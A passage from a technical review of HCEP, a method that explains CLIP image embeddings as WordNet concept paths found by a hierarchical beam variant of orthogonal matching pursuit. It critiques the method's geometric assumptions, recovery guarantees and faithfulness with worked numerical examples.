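The causal argument does not automatically apply to images, because it concerns word vectors in the final layer of a language model, after whitening, while HCEP uses averages of CLIP image embeddings. Averages also may not be the best way to estimate concept vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in language models, directions trained to separate concepts recovered WordNet's "is a" relations better than averages did in every domain tested.

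### The same geometry in random data

The main objection is that this orthogonality would appear regardless of what the model had learned. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made this case in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025). They ran Park et al.'s code on emotions and found joy and sadness at right angles, although the two should point away from each other. They got the same geometry with nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and even after replacing the model's trained word vectors with random ones.

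Part of the explanation is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The simplexes are no more surprising, because any handful of random vectors forms a simplex of some kind, and only a *regular* one would be informative.

The rest of the explanation applies directly to HCEP. Take six words whose vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and call the first three "bleggs". The average of those three is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The first word minus this average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the made-up category satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. (Golechha and colleagues print the sum of the three vectors instead of their average, which would give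 −2 instead of 0.) The vectors don't have to be perpendicular. In any group of vectors with equal lengths and equal angles between them, each vector minus the group's average is orthogonal to that average, whatever the vectors mean.

Park et al. had anticipated some of this. They noticed that orthogonality persisted when they shuffled the word vectors, because every mammal word is also an animal word, so both estimates reuse the same data. They therefore re-estimated each category from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, roughly nine times the typical size for random vectors. Golechha and colleagues don't address this test.

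The difference is real, but it supports a weaker claim than the causal theory. A rough calculation with plain averages of unrelated vectors gives −0.24 when a child category has half of its parent's words, because the parent's sample misses some of the child's. Real categories can avoid this negative value if their words resemble one another, since the sampled words are then similar to the missing ones. The test therefore confirms that words cluster by category. The interventions are better evidence on whether "animal" and "mammal versus bird" act as independent controls in the model.

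Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reached a similar middle position. They observed that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. From this they proved that the main directions of variation in simple word embeddings first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Small WordNet trees showed this pattern far more clearly than shuffled labels did, both in word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, and in Gemma. The result held with and without whitening, so whitening alone can't explain it.

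Nava and Wyart repeated the orthogonality test, using separate 70% samples, on Gemma and on artificial embeddings computed only from their co-occurrence formula. Both results were close to orthogonal but not exactly so, even though the artificial embeddings contained no noise. On this account, the hierarchy in the vectors is real and requires no special mechanism to keep general and specific concepts apart. That would be enough for HCEP, because its search only requires the directions to exist. But the evidence is from text, and nobody has derived the corresponding result for averaged images.

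### Measurements in CLIP

Nguyen and colleagues measured both the cones and the orthogonality on ImageNet. For the cones, they counted how many non-descendants of each node fall inside its cone. The November 2025 draft gives an average of 4.25% and a median of zero. The mean excess angle, which is how far these non-descendants reach into the cone, is 0.21°.

The median is less impressive than it looks. A leaf has no descendants, so if each cone is just wide enough to hold its node's descendants, a leaf's cone has no width and nothing can fall inside it. ImageNet's hierarchy has 1,860 nodes, and 1,000 of them (54%) are classes and therefore leaves. If the measurement includes them, they all score zero and the median has to be zero. The average for the remaining nodes would then be about 9%, or roughly 170 intruders per cone. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether they included the leaves.

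The excess angle also needs rescaling because it counts every node outside the cone as zero, and about 96% of them are outside. Dividing 0.21° by 4.25% gives an average of roughly 5° for the nodes that intrude, and this average barely depends on whether leaves are included. It is large compared with the cones that Proposition 3.2 prescribes below the top level. Some intrusions may be harmless, because a node's own ancestors also count as non-descendants, but a path has at most about 13 of them.

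Even with these corrections, most nodes lie outside most cones, as a useful hierarchy requires. Without the same count for a shuffled taxonomy, it is harder to judge how much the taxonomy contributes to this result. The measurement also uses averages, while the search has to place individual photos, which can be much farther from their class vector than that vector is from its siblings.

To test for orthogonality, Nguyen and colleagues plotted the cosine between each child-minus-parent difference and the parent. They found that the cosines centre near zero for actual parents but not for randomly chosen ones. They concluded that hierarchical orthogonality holds in CLIP, but neither finding is strong evidence for this.

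The cosines centre near zero by construction. Sibling atoms sum to zero, so their inner products with the parent average exactly zero, and this would be true even for images of pure noise. Cosines are also divided by the atoms' lengths, so their average can differ a little from zero, but they can't all have the same sign. The draft also included more distant ancestors, for which the same cancellation holds if the descendants are weighted appropriately.

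The arithmetic also explains why the random pairs are far from zero. If two unrelated nodes z and w have equal length and are separated by an angle φ, the cosine between z − w and w is −sin(φ/2), which is −0.5 at 60°. The cosine is therefore negative whenever the two vectors differ. The draft's plot does show negative values for random pairs, although its caption has "significantly higher" where the published caption for CIFAR-100 has "lower". Park et al.'s comparison with random parents has the same weakness.

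That leaves the spread of the cosines around zero. A narrow spread would mean that individual children, and not only their average, are nearly orthogonal to their parent. But siblings that are about equally far apart also produce a narrow spread, as the bleggs did. An informative test would be to reassign the 1,000 classes to the leaves at random, recompute all the averages, and see whether the spread widens. Nguyen and colleagues report no such test. Until someone runs it, the CLIP measurements give some support to the cones but very little to the claim that CLIP has learned hierarchical orthogonality.

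### Hyperbolic space for deep trees

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking angles limit how deep a hierarchy can go, and they name hyperbolic space as an alternative. A circle's circumference grows in proportion to its radius on a flat plane, but almost exponentially in hyperbolic space, as 2π sinh(r) when the curvature is −1. At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000 in hyperbolic space, compared with 63 on a flat plane. The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so each level can sit a fixed distance farther out than the last without crowding. For 25 children per node, about 3.2 units per level is enough.

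Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela published hyperbolic embeddings of hierarchies in 2017, and Karan Desai and colleagues applied the idea to images and captions in 2023. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) represents hierarchies in a closely related geometry, that of spacetime. However, Park et al. found no hyperbolic structure in the language models they studied.

Hyperbolic space doesn't suit HCEP as it stands, because it has no ordinary vector addition. Atoms are differences between vectors and an explanation is their sum, so both would need new definitions, and HCEP would have to replace its existing CLIP encoder with one trained for the new space. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an ordinary encoder to reflect the hierarchy. That would keep explanations as sums of atoms and could widen the angles between siblings, but it would require extra training that HCEP currently avoids.

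## Searching the taxonomy for the path

HCEP chooses atoms based on a single photo's embedding. A dictionary with 1,859 atoms, about the size of ImageNet's, contains more than 10³⁴ sets of 14, so HCEP uses a greedy search, which adds one atom at a time and never removes one.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The search is a modified form of orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which Y. C. Pati, R. Rezaiifar and P. S. Krishnaprasad published in 1993. As Nguyen and colleagues write it, the standard algorithm runs as follows:

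1. Start with an empty support and set the residual equal to the embedding x.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the residual and every atom, ignore the signs, and add the atom with the highest value to the support.
3. Refit the coefficients of all atoms in the support by least squares.
4. Subtract the fitted sum from x to get the new residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the residual is shorter than a chosen tolerance or the search has taken a chosen number of steps.

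OMP keeps the code sparse by limiting the number of steps, so it doesn't need the penalty λ from the sparse-coding objective. Step 3 refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms, whereas plain matching pursuit fits only the newest atom and leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged. After this refit, the residual is perpendicular to every atom chosen so far, so choosing one of them again wouldn't reduce the error.

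This can go wrong even without noise, as in the earlier hand-set example where the cat is at (4, 0, 2, 1, 0). The table gives each atom's alignment, which is the absolute cosine similarity from step 2.

| Atom | Alignment at the start | Alignment after choosing "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.873 | 0 |
| mammal − animal | 0.436 | 0.894 |
| cat − mammal | 0.218 | 0.447 |
| dog − mammal | 0 | 0 |
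| toy | 0 | 0 |
| plush cat − toy | 0.463 | 0.949 |

OMP starts correctly with "animal", which leaves the residual (0, 0, 2, 1, 0). Two atoms of the true path are still missing, and plush cat − toy points partly along each of them. OMP therefore leaves the true path by picking plush cat − toy over mammal − animal, which covers only one of the two.

Refitting gives plush cat − toy a coefficient of 1.5 and leaves the residual (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0). Now mammal − animal and cat − mammal tie at 0.707. If OMP selects the mammal atom, the next refit lowers the plush cat coefficient to 1, sets the mammal coefficient to 0.5, and reproduces the cat exactly. If it selects the cat atom, the refit is also exact, but the coefficients are 2 on plush cat − toy and −1 on cat − mammal, so the code represents a live cat by subtracting what distinguishes a cat from other mammals. In both cases the residual is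 zero, so the search stops with one wrong atom in the support and one correct atom missing.

Real photos produce similar errors. On a 2026 poster, Nguyen and colleagues show a photo of a plow. A classifier labeled it correctly from OMP's code, but the code also included the atoms that separate snowmobiles from other tracked vehicles and typewriter keyboards from other devices.

### Two changes to the search

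HCEP's own search is called hierarchical beam OMP (HB-OMP). It keeps the refitting and changes how the search moves:

- **Only children are eligible.** The first atom must belong to a child of the root, and each later atom to a child of the last chosen node.
- **Several candidate paths stay in play.** At each level, the search keeps the B paths with the smallest residuals. This technique is called beam search, and B is the beam size.

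The first change is enough for the noiseless cat. At the top level, "animal" scores 0.873 and "toy" scores 0. The only child of "animal" in this taxonomy is "mammal", so the search can no longer choose plush cat − toy. Below "mammal", the alignment with what remains is 1 for the cat atom and 0 for the dog atom. The search returns animal → mammal → cat, with a coefficient of 1 on each atom.

Restricting the search to children has a cost, because an early mistake rules out every correct choice below it. The beam is there to limit this damage. Suppose a photo shows a live cat surrounded by toys, and its embedding is (2, 2.1, 2, 1, 0). "Toy" now fits slightly better than "animal". With B = 1, the search follows "toy" and ends at "plush cat". With B = 2, it continues both paths, and their squared residuals develop like this:

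| Level | Best path through "animal" | Path through "toy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal: 9.41 | toy: 9.00 |
| 2 | mammal: 5.41 | plush cat: 4.50 |
| 3 | cat: 4.41 | plush cat: 4.50 (already at a leaf) |

The path through "animal" is behind for two levels and comes out ahead at the third. At each level, HB-OMP extends every surviving path by up to B of its best-aligned children. It then refits the extended paths, pools the results, and keeps the B paths with the smallest residuals. A path that has reached a leaf stays in the pool unchanged. HB-OMP finally returns the path with the smallest residual.

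This last rule favours longer paths, because an extra atom can shrink the residual but never increase it. The cat path in the table has three atoms and the plush cat path only two. With a penalty of 0.3 per atom, the objective would be 5.31 for the cat path and 5.10 for the plush cat path, so the search would choose the plush cat path. The bias is probably small when an extra atom only fits random noise, since one direction out of 768 can fit very little of it. It could matter more when the photo differs from its class average in a systematic way, for instance because of the background.

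### When OMP is guaranteed to succeed

Joel Tropp gave a condition in 2004 under which OMP must find the right atoms if there is no noise. It uses a number called the exact recovery coefficient (ERC), which takes three steps to compute for a given path:

1. Scale all atoms to length 1.
2. For each atom outside the path, find the combination of path atoms that comes closest to it, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients.
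3. Take the largest of these sums.

If the ERC is below 1, OMP recovers the path in as many steps as the path has atoms.

Without noise, the embedding is a combination of path atoms, and so is the residual as long as OMP has chosen only path atoms. An outside atom's inner product with the residual is therefore a weighted sum of the path atoms' inner products with it, where the weights are the coefficients from step 2. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1, the outside atom's inner product is smaller in absolute value than the best path atom's.

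In the cat example, the path atoms point along the first, third and fourth coordinates. Scaled to length 1, plush cat − toy is (0, 0, 0.707, 0.707, 0), so its coefficients add up to 1.41. The sums for "toy" and for dog − mammal are zero because both are perpendicular to the path. The ERC over the full dictionary is 1.41, so OMP is not guaranteed to recover the path. If the dog atom is the only alternative to the path atoms, the ERC is 0 and recovery is guaranteed.

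OMP can still recover the path for some images when the ERC is above 1, because the coefficient depends only on the atoms, while the outcome also depends on how strongly each one is present. For a photo of a slightly less cat-like cat, with the embedding (4, 0, 2, 0.8, 0), the second residual's inner product is 2 with the mammal atom and 1.98 with the plush cat atom. OMP therefore selects "mammal" and goes on to recover the whole path, although the ERC is still 1.41.

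A simpler guarantee uses only the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. OMP recovers every code with s atoms if s < ½(1 + 1/μ). This guarantee doesn't cover full paths in ImageNet's taxonomy. A path with 14 atoms needs a μ below 1/27, or 0.037. Sibling atoms below the top level sum to zero, so some pair among b siblings must have an absolute cosine of at least 1/(b − 1). With at most 25 children per node, μ is at least 1/24, or 0.042, and smaller families raise this lower bound much further.

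### What Proposition 4.1 proves

Nguyen and colleagues use the ERC to justify searching along the tree. Their informal Proposition 4.1 states that when HB-OMP extends a correct partial path, it is less likely than OMP to pick a wrong atom next. The formal version concerns guarantees, not probabilities. It states that in some cases the ERC is at least 1 over the full dictionary but below 1 over a restricted set of atoms that still contains the whole path.

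The ERC is a maximum over the atoms outside the path, so removing some of those atoms can't increase it. If the atom responsible for the high value is among those removed, the ERC may drop below 1. In the cat example, removing plush cat − toy lowers the ERC from 1.41 to 0.

This is a real advantage, but the proposition applies only if the restriction has kept every atom of the true path, so it doesn't protect against choosing "toy" instead of "animal" at the first level. It also assumes that the embedding is an exact sum of path atoms, which is not true of any photo's embedding.

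The proof also does not fully cover the algorithm, because it applies Tropp's theorem to OMP on the restricted set, where OMP may choose the path's atoms in any order. HB-OMP has to choose them from top to bottom, even when a deeper atom fits the residual much better. Suppose a path has three perpendicular atoms with lengths 4, 1 and 3. Let the second node have a sibling whose atom, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.7 along the third path atom and is otherwise perpendicular to the path. The ERC over the path and this sibling is 0.7, so restricted OMP must succeed, which it does by picking the first atom, then the third, then the second.

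HB-OMP can't take the third atom yet. After the first step, it compares the correct second atom, whose inner product with the residual is 1, with the sibling's scaled atom, whose inner product is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. With B = 1, it takes the sibling and leaves the correct path, even though the ERC is below 1. With B = 2, it keeps both and finds the correct path one level later. This can't happen if the next atom on the path is always the best aligned of those remaining, as it is when contributions shrink towards the leaves. The proposition would need a condition like this to guarantee that HB-OMP succeeds with a single path.

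### Opposite siblings

A more practical weakness is that HB-OMP ignores the sign of the alignment, so siblings with opposite atoms tie, as cat and dog do in the averaged version of the example. Noise can't break the tie, because any residual has the same absolute alignment with both atoms. The choice therefore depends on the order of the list or a rounding error. The same problem occurs wherever a parent below the root has exactly two children.

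For siblings higher up, a beam usually solves the problem. Suppose "animal" has exactly two children, "mammal" and "bird", and the photo shows a cat. Both candidate paths have the same residual at this level, and with B = 2 both survive. At the next level, the path through "mammal" can add the cat atom, which fits the residual, while the path through "bird" can add only differences between kinds of bird, which usually fit worse. With B = 1, the search keeps only one of the two paths and cannot correct a wrong choice.

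If the two siblings are leaves, as cat and dog are, there is no next level, so even a very large beam doesn't help. The predicted label can still be right, because HCEP passes the whole code, including its signs, to a linear classifier, which can learn that a negative dog coefficient means "cat". The error would then lower support precision and recall but not accuracy.

Small sibling groups are common in ImageNet's part of WordNet. Its inner nodes have 2.25 children on average, so at least 37% of them must have only one or two.

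Larger families can also come close to a tie. For example, a parent might have three children, two similar dog breeds and a whale, with atoms (−1, 0.2), (−1, −0.2) and (2, 0), which sum to zero as averaging requires. A whale photo with residual (2, 0) has an alignment of 1 with the whale atom and 0.98 with each dog atom, because alignment ignores the sign of the cosine, which is negative for the dogs. A sideways deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the residual's length, is enough to rank a dog breed above the whale.

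Ranking by signed alignment would fix both cases, because the wrong siblings have negative values. The true path has coefficients near 1, so there is little reason to look for strongly negative ones. A photo that is highly atypical of its class might have a negative coefficient on the correct atom, and signed ranking would then favour a sibling. But such a photo lies on the sibling's side of the parent, so we can't expect a search based on this dictionary to do better.

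Exact ties also limit Proposition 4.1. If a path passes through one of two opposite siblings, the other sibling's atom is −1 times a path atom. Its coefficient sum is exactly 1, so the ERC can't be below 1 on any set that includes both siblings, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### The synthetic test

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two searches on artificial data where they knew the correct path. They built a tree with seven levels and three children per node in 50 dimensions, following the geometry of cones and right angles. This gave 2,187 leaves and 3,280 atoms, including the root. They generated five embeddings per leaf, 10,935 in total, by adding a little Gaussian noise to the leaf's vector.

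HB-OMP had higher support precision and recall than OMP for all the code sizes Nguyen and colleagues plotted, from one to eight atoms. They say the evaluation covers varying noise levels and depths, but their listed settings include only one noise level and one depth.

The test is a reasonable check that the algorithm works under its own assumptions, but it can't show much more, because every artificial embedding comes from a single path and only HB-OMP uses this fact. Using it would improve even random guesses. A random walk down the tree would pick the right atom at the first level a third of the time, at the second a ninth of the time, and so on, for an average precision of 7%, compared with 0.2% for seven atoms drawn at random from the whole dictionary.

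The noise adds little difficulty. The construction's formulas make even the shortest atoms, those of the leaves, at least 0.04 long, while the noise along any single direction is typically 0.003. Most of the difficulty comes from crowding thousands of atoms into 50 dimensions. If the atoms outside a path pointed in random directions, roughly a sixth of them, or several hundred, would have coefficient sums above 1 for a path of seven perpendicular atoms. OMP has to consider all of these, whereas HB-OMP compares three siblings at a time.

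Two settings limit what we can conclude from the result about the theory and about real taxonomies. With a factor of 0.4, the cones shrink more slowly than Proposition 3.2 requires, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that they stay apart. The siblings also always come in equally spaced threes, so exact ties between opposite atoms, the weakest point of the published algorithm, never occur. A tree with two children per node would have tested how the algorithm handles these ties.

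### Cost and runtime

Nguyen and colleagues give the computational complexity of OMP as O(T|D|), where T is the number of steps and |D| is the number of atoms in the dictionary. They give the complexity of HB-OMP as O(T·B·b·|D_active|), where B is the beam size, b is the number of children per node, and |D_active| is the number of atoms eligible at each level. They caution that HB-OMP can require a lot of computation when trees are deep or nodes have many children.

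For ImageNet, OMP compares the residual with about 1,859 atoms at every step and then refits once. HB-OMP with a beam of 32 makes fewer comparisons, at most 32 × 25 = 800 per level and about 72 if the nodes have the average 2.25 children. But it refits each extended path separately, and these many small least-squares problems account for most of the extra work.

The experiments used beam sizes of 8 for ImageNette, 16 for CIFAR-100 and 32 for ImageNet. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so a beam of 8 can hold most of its paths, and the search is close to exhaustive. A beam of 32 can hold only a small fraction of ImageNet's thousand or more paths.

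Widening the beam is less of a runtime problem than the formula suggests, because a graphics processor can refit the candidate paths in parallel. On ImageNet, with 12 training images per class and codes of 14 atoms, widening the beam from 1 to 32 improved support precision, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the additional runtime as modest.

At this scale, an exact search would also be feasible, because a tree has only one path per leaf. The calculation could go as follows:

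1. For each node, take the part of its atom that is perpendicular to all its ancestors' atoms, and scale it to length 1. This depends only on the dictionary, so it needs doing once.
2. For a new image, compute the inner product of x with each of these vectors and square it.
3. Add up the squares along each path from the root to a leaf. The squared residual of that path is ‖x‖² minus this sum.

For the cat among toys, ‖x‖² is 13.41. Subtracting the cat path's squares (4, 4 and 1) leaves 4.41, and subtracting the plush cat path's squares (4.41 and 4.5) leaves 4.50. Both remainders match the table above, and no search was necessary.

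The whole procedure takes one inner product per node, about as many as a single step of OMP. The 78 extra links in ImageNet's hierarchy add some work, because a node with several routes from the root needs a separate vector for each route. Nguyen and colleagues compare HB-OMP with OMP and other classifiers, but not with an exact search over paths. Precision improved as the beam widened, and comparing HB-OMP with an exact search would show how many of the remaining errors come from the search and how many from the embedding or the dictionary. An exact search wouldn't resolve ties between opposite leaves, because their paths have equal residuals.

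The beam becomes more useful when the number of possible codes is much larger than the number of leaves, for example if an image could contain several objects and its explanation needed several paths. HCEP doesn't cover that case because it assumes each image belongs to one leaf class. It will also return a path for an object missing from the taxonomy. For unusual members of a known class, such as a cat with three legs, Nguyen and colleagues expect the search to find the right path and suggest using a large residual as a warning sign.

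### Earlier tree-structured sparse coding

Nguyen and colleagues describe HB-OMP as a variant of the two tree-based algorithms from 2006, with beam search added. Those algorithms used their trees for different purposes. To speed up matching pursuit, Jost, Vandergheynst and Frossard grouped similar atoms into clusters, grouped the clusters again, and used the resulting tree to find a good atom without checking every one. Each pass from the root to a leaf found one atom, and the next pass started again from the root. In HCEP, a single pass produces the whole code because every node on the path contributes an atom.

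La and Do's tree-based OMP is closer to HCEP in this respect. They worked with wavelets, which describe a signal at several levels of detail. A sharp edge in an image produces large coefficients at the same place on many levels, so these coefficients form a connected tree. La and Do used this pattern to reconstruct signals from few measurements. A signal can have edges in several places, so its tree may branch, whereas HCEP permits only one path.

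In 2011, Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a penalty. They grouped each node with all its descendants and summed the lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors. An atom deep in the tree belongs to many groups, so using it adds a lot to the penalty unless its ancestors are already in use. Minimising the penalty takes about as much computation as ordinary sparse coding with absolute values. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this penalty for unreliable taxonomies.

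The cat example illustrates how such a penalty behaves. With atoms scaled to length 1, the correct path has coefficients of 4, 2 and 1. The exact alternative, "animal" plus half of mammal − animal plus plush cat − toy, has coefficients of 4, 1 and 1.41. The absolute values sum to 7 for the correct path and 6.41 for the alternative, so ordinary sparse coding, which penalizes this sum, selects the wrong explanation. With equal weights on all groups, Jenatton and colleagues' penalty is lower for the correct path, at 7.82 compared with 7.95 for the alternative.

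However, a blend of the two has a lower penalty than either, at 7.79. It uses the whole cat path plus about a third of plush cat − toy. A softer rule that allowed such blends would let a photo's explanation draw on other branches when the taxonomy is bad, but explanations would often contain small amounts of atoms from those branches, and someone would have to decide which to ignore.

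## What the recovered path explains about a label

For each photo, HCEP outputs a class label and a path of atoms with coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues present the path as the reason for the label. Their argument has three premises:

1. The search gives non-zero coefficients only to atoms on a single path.
2. The classifier that picks the label is linear, and its only input is this code.
3. A person can understand what each atom means.

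If all three hold, everything the label depends on after the embedding is open to inspection.

The first two premises hold by construction, but they concern the coefficients as well as the names. The classifier's scores depend on the size and sign of each coefficient, so two photos with the same path can get different labels. The label also doesn't have to match the leaf at the end of the path. With the opposite cat and dog atoms described earlier, a photo whose path ends in "dog" can correctly be labeled "cat". The classifier does base that label on the code, but someone who reads only the names would be confused. A complete explanation would list the classifier's weights next to the coefficients.

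### The plow example

For the plow photo mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues compare OMP's code with HCEP's. OMP selects the atoms for snowmobile, typewriter keyboard, armor plate, shovel and tool. HCEP selects those for artifact, instrumentality, implement, tool and plow, which form a single path down to the class. Only "tool" appears in both codes, and the classifier predicts "plow" from either code.

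OMP's classifier also takes only the code as input, so its label depends on the snowmobile atom in the same way that HCEP's label depends on "implement". OMP's list is therefore just as faithful to the computation as HCEP's, although HCEP's is more consistent with the taxonomy.

If people read an atom as a statement of what the photo shows, consistency matters, because a plow is neither a snowmobile nor a keyboard. But an inconsistent atom can still contain information about the picture. The shovel atom might reflect the plow's blade, and the snowmobile atom might reflect snow or tracks. HCEP's path gives no such detail, because "instrumentality" and "implement" apply to every plow and to most other tools.

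### The opaque encoder

HCEP's explanation starts at the embedding, so the path doesn't show which parts of the photo led CLIP to produce that embedding. The explanation would be the same whether CLIP placed the photo near "plow" because of the plow itself or because of the furrowed field behind it.

HCEP is a post-hoc method that describes the output of CLIP's encoder, which OpenAI trained without regard to WordNet paths. This matters when explaining CLIP's own decision, the class whose text is closest to the image, because HCEP's classifier is a separate predictor and may choose a different class. Nguyen and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same embeddings, but they don't report how often the two agree on a label.

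A related method shows roughly how large such a gap can be. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, grouped class vectors into a binary tree by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. They named each inner node after the closest WordNet entry. To classify an image, they walked down from the root, choosing the closer child at each step. They divided the accuracy of this walk by the accuracy of ordinary zero-shot classification, which compares the image with all classes at once. The table shows averages over 13 models and over trees built from images, texts or both.

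| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot accuracy | Tree accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 82% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% |

Schwalbe and colleagues use the ratio as a measure of faithfulness and acknowledge a remaining "faithfulness gap". The ratio tends to overstate faithfulness, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many images. On ImageNet, the difference in accuracy alone means that the walk and the ordinary classifier disagreed on at least 49.5% of images on average. HCEP may do much better, since it uses a beam and builds its vectors from images. Vectors built from images also gave higher ratios in this study (63%, against 39% for texts). Still, a path through a tree can differ greatly from what the underlying model would have decided.

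Human categories may also be the wrong ones for describing an encoder. Schwalbe and colleagues found that models with higher zero-shot accuracy tended to have trees that agreed less with human ontologies. In a tree built from SigLIP's image embeddings, birds and deer shared a parent whose closest WordNet entry was "avifaunal". HCEP would describe the same embeddings with WordNet's groups, even if the encoder organises them differently.

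### Does the label already imply the path?

The most serious objection to path explanations is that the label makes them redundant. In a tree, each leaf has exactly one path to the root. Anyone with the label "plow" and a copy of WordNet can write down artifact → instrumentality → implement → tool → plow without seeing the photo. A black-box classifier could "explain" all its labels with the same lookup, and its explanations would never violate the hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues don't include this lookup among their baselines. A few classes have several paths to the root, but they hardly weaken the objection, because noise can determine which path the search returns.

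HCEP uses the atoms to compute the label, whereas the lookup adds them afterwards, but nobody could detect this difference by comparing the two lists of names. The path can tell a person something new only through parts of the output that the label doesn't determine.

The coefficients differ between photos of the same class, but they may be least reliable near the leaves, where the atoms are probably shortest. Nguyen and colleagues plot the coefficients for the plow, but they score explanations by support precision and recall, which don't depend on the coefficients.

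The size of the residual also varies between photos of the same class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using it as a warning sign, based on earlier results about sparse coding with corrupted data, but report no experiment of their own. A useful threshold would have to allow for the residuals of ordinary photos, which are probably large.

Another defence is that a path can be partly right. If the search mistakes a plow for a shovel, "artifact", "instrumentality", "implement" and "tool" are still correct. Nguyen and colleagues test this with support precision and recall, which give partial credit. But looking up the wrong label "shovel" in the taxonomy would produce the same correct ancestors. To benefit from a partly correct path, a user would need to know which steps to trust, and HCEP doesn't attach a probability to any of them.

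The runner-up paths in the beam seem more promising. For the cat among toys in the previous section, the cat path only narrowly beat the plush cat path. A user who saw both would know that the decision was close and that the doubt was between an animal and a toy. An ordinary classifier can also list its second choice, and a user could then look up where the two paths split. HCEP would also show how much each atom reduced the residual. But the published algorithm returns only the best path, and Nguyen and colleagues don't evaluate the others as explanations.

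### Decision trees and prototypes

Some older methods avoid the redundancy by providing separate evidence for each step. An early example is *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), in which Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton classify an image with a series of learned filters, one per decision. They argue that a person can understand a classification by examining the filters along the path to the leaf.

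*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turns the last layer of an ordinary image classifier into a tree. Each class's weight vector in that layer becomes the vector of a leaf, and each inner node's vector is the average of the leaf vectors below it. At each node, the model compares the image with the children's vectors and converts the results into probabilities. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the leaf with the highest product. The user sees a path such as "Animal (90%) → Mammal (95%)", with percentages that a taxonomy alone doesn't provide.

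Wan and colleagues built the tree by clustering the weight vectors, because WordNet groups things by meaning, not appearance. For example, photos of birds can look more like photos of planes than of cats, since both often show the sky. The clustered tree reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.1% for WordNet's, but its inner nodes were harder to name. They named each one after the closest WordNet ancestor its classes share, though the classes might actually be grouped by setting, such as water for fish and boats. WordNet has few names for such groups, so a tree that follows the model more closely can end up with misleading labels.

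*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides visual evidence instead of probabilities. Its network learns a set of prototypes for each branching point, each a patch from a training image. To explain why it labeled a photo a capuchin monkey, the network displays the patches that led it to classify the photo as an animal, then as a primate, and finally as a capuchin. A heat map marks where each patch matched the photo. On 15 ImageNet classes, the network averaged 82.6% accuracy, about the same as comparable networks without prototypes (82.2%) but 2.3 points below the network that supplied its starting weights.

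These explanations are specific to the photo, but people still have to work out what a prototype means. One vehicle prototype clearly responded to wheels. An ambulance prototype seemed to respond to various kinds of text, and its closest matches included an assault rifle and a wine bottle. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticises hierarchical prototypes for not explaining decisions in words. Its model has two layers of named concepts, one more abstract than the other, and predicts classes at two levels. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (ICLR 2026) also builds a hierarchy of concepts into the predictor. If the concepts are properties that vary within a class, such as colour or posture, readers can no longer work out the explanation from the label alone.

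Highlighted patches also may not support the decision. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) examined vision transformers, networks in which every region of an image can exchange information with every other region. The test encoded only the highlighted regions. Models with part or prototype explanations lost most of their accuracy, so the highlighted regions had been carrying information from elsewhere in the image. This result may not apply to Hase and colleagues' network, which has a different architecture.

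### Putting atoms into words

HCEP's atoms come with the names of two categories, such as bear → polar bear, but not with a description of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues add descriptions in an optional step that plays no part in the classification:

1. For every parent and child in the taxonomy, the language model GPT-5 writes a text about what distinguishes the child.
2. CLIP's text encoder embeds all these texts.
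3. For each atom, they find the ten texts whose embeddings are most similar to it.
4. GPT-5 condenses those ten into a phrase of three to ten words.

The result is "thick matte white fur blending with snow" for the step from bear to polar bear, and "round, bright orange, pebbled rind" for the step from citrus to orange. These descriptions are much easier to understand than a 768-entry vector, and they sound right.

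The ten closest texts are better evidence of what the atom represents than the final phrase. For polar bear, they include "White cue ball", "White plumage in winter season" and "White coat with lemon markings", which GPT-5 probably wrote for a billiard ball, a bird and a dog. These apparent mismatches support the claim that the atom represents whiteness. A language model asked about polar bears would hardly mention billiards, so the match must come from the vectors.

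The final phrase also contains details that aren't in the list. The phrase for polar bear mentions snow, but none of its ten texts do; the closest is about white fur blending with its surroundings. The phrase for container → basket includes "with handles", but no text in its list mentions a handle. The last step's prompt names both categories, so GPT-5 can add details about polar bears and baskets from its training. The prompt also tells GPT-5 to describe visible features and leave out the category names, so the answer would sound like a visual description even if the atom contained nothing visual.

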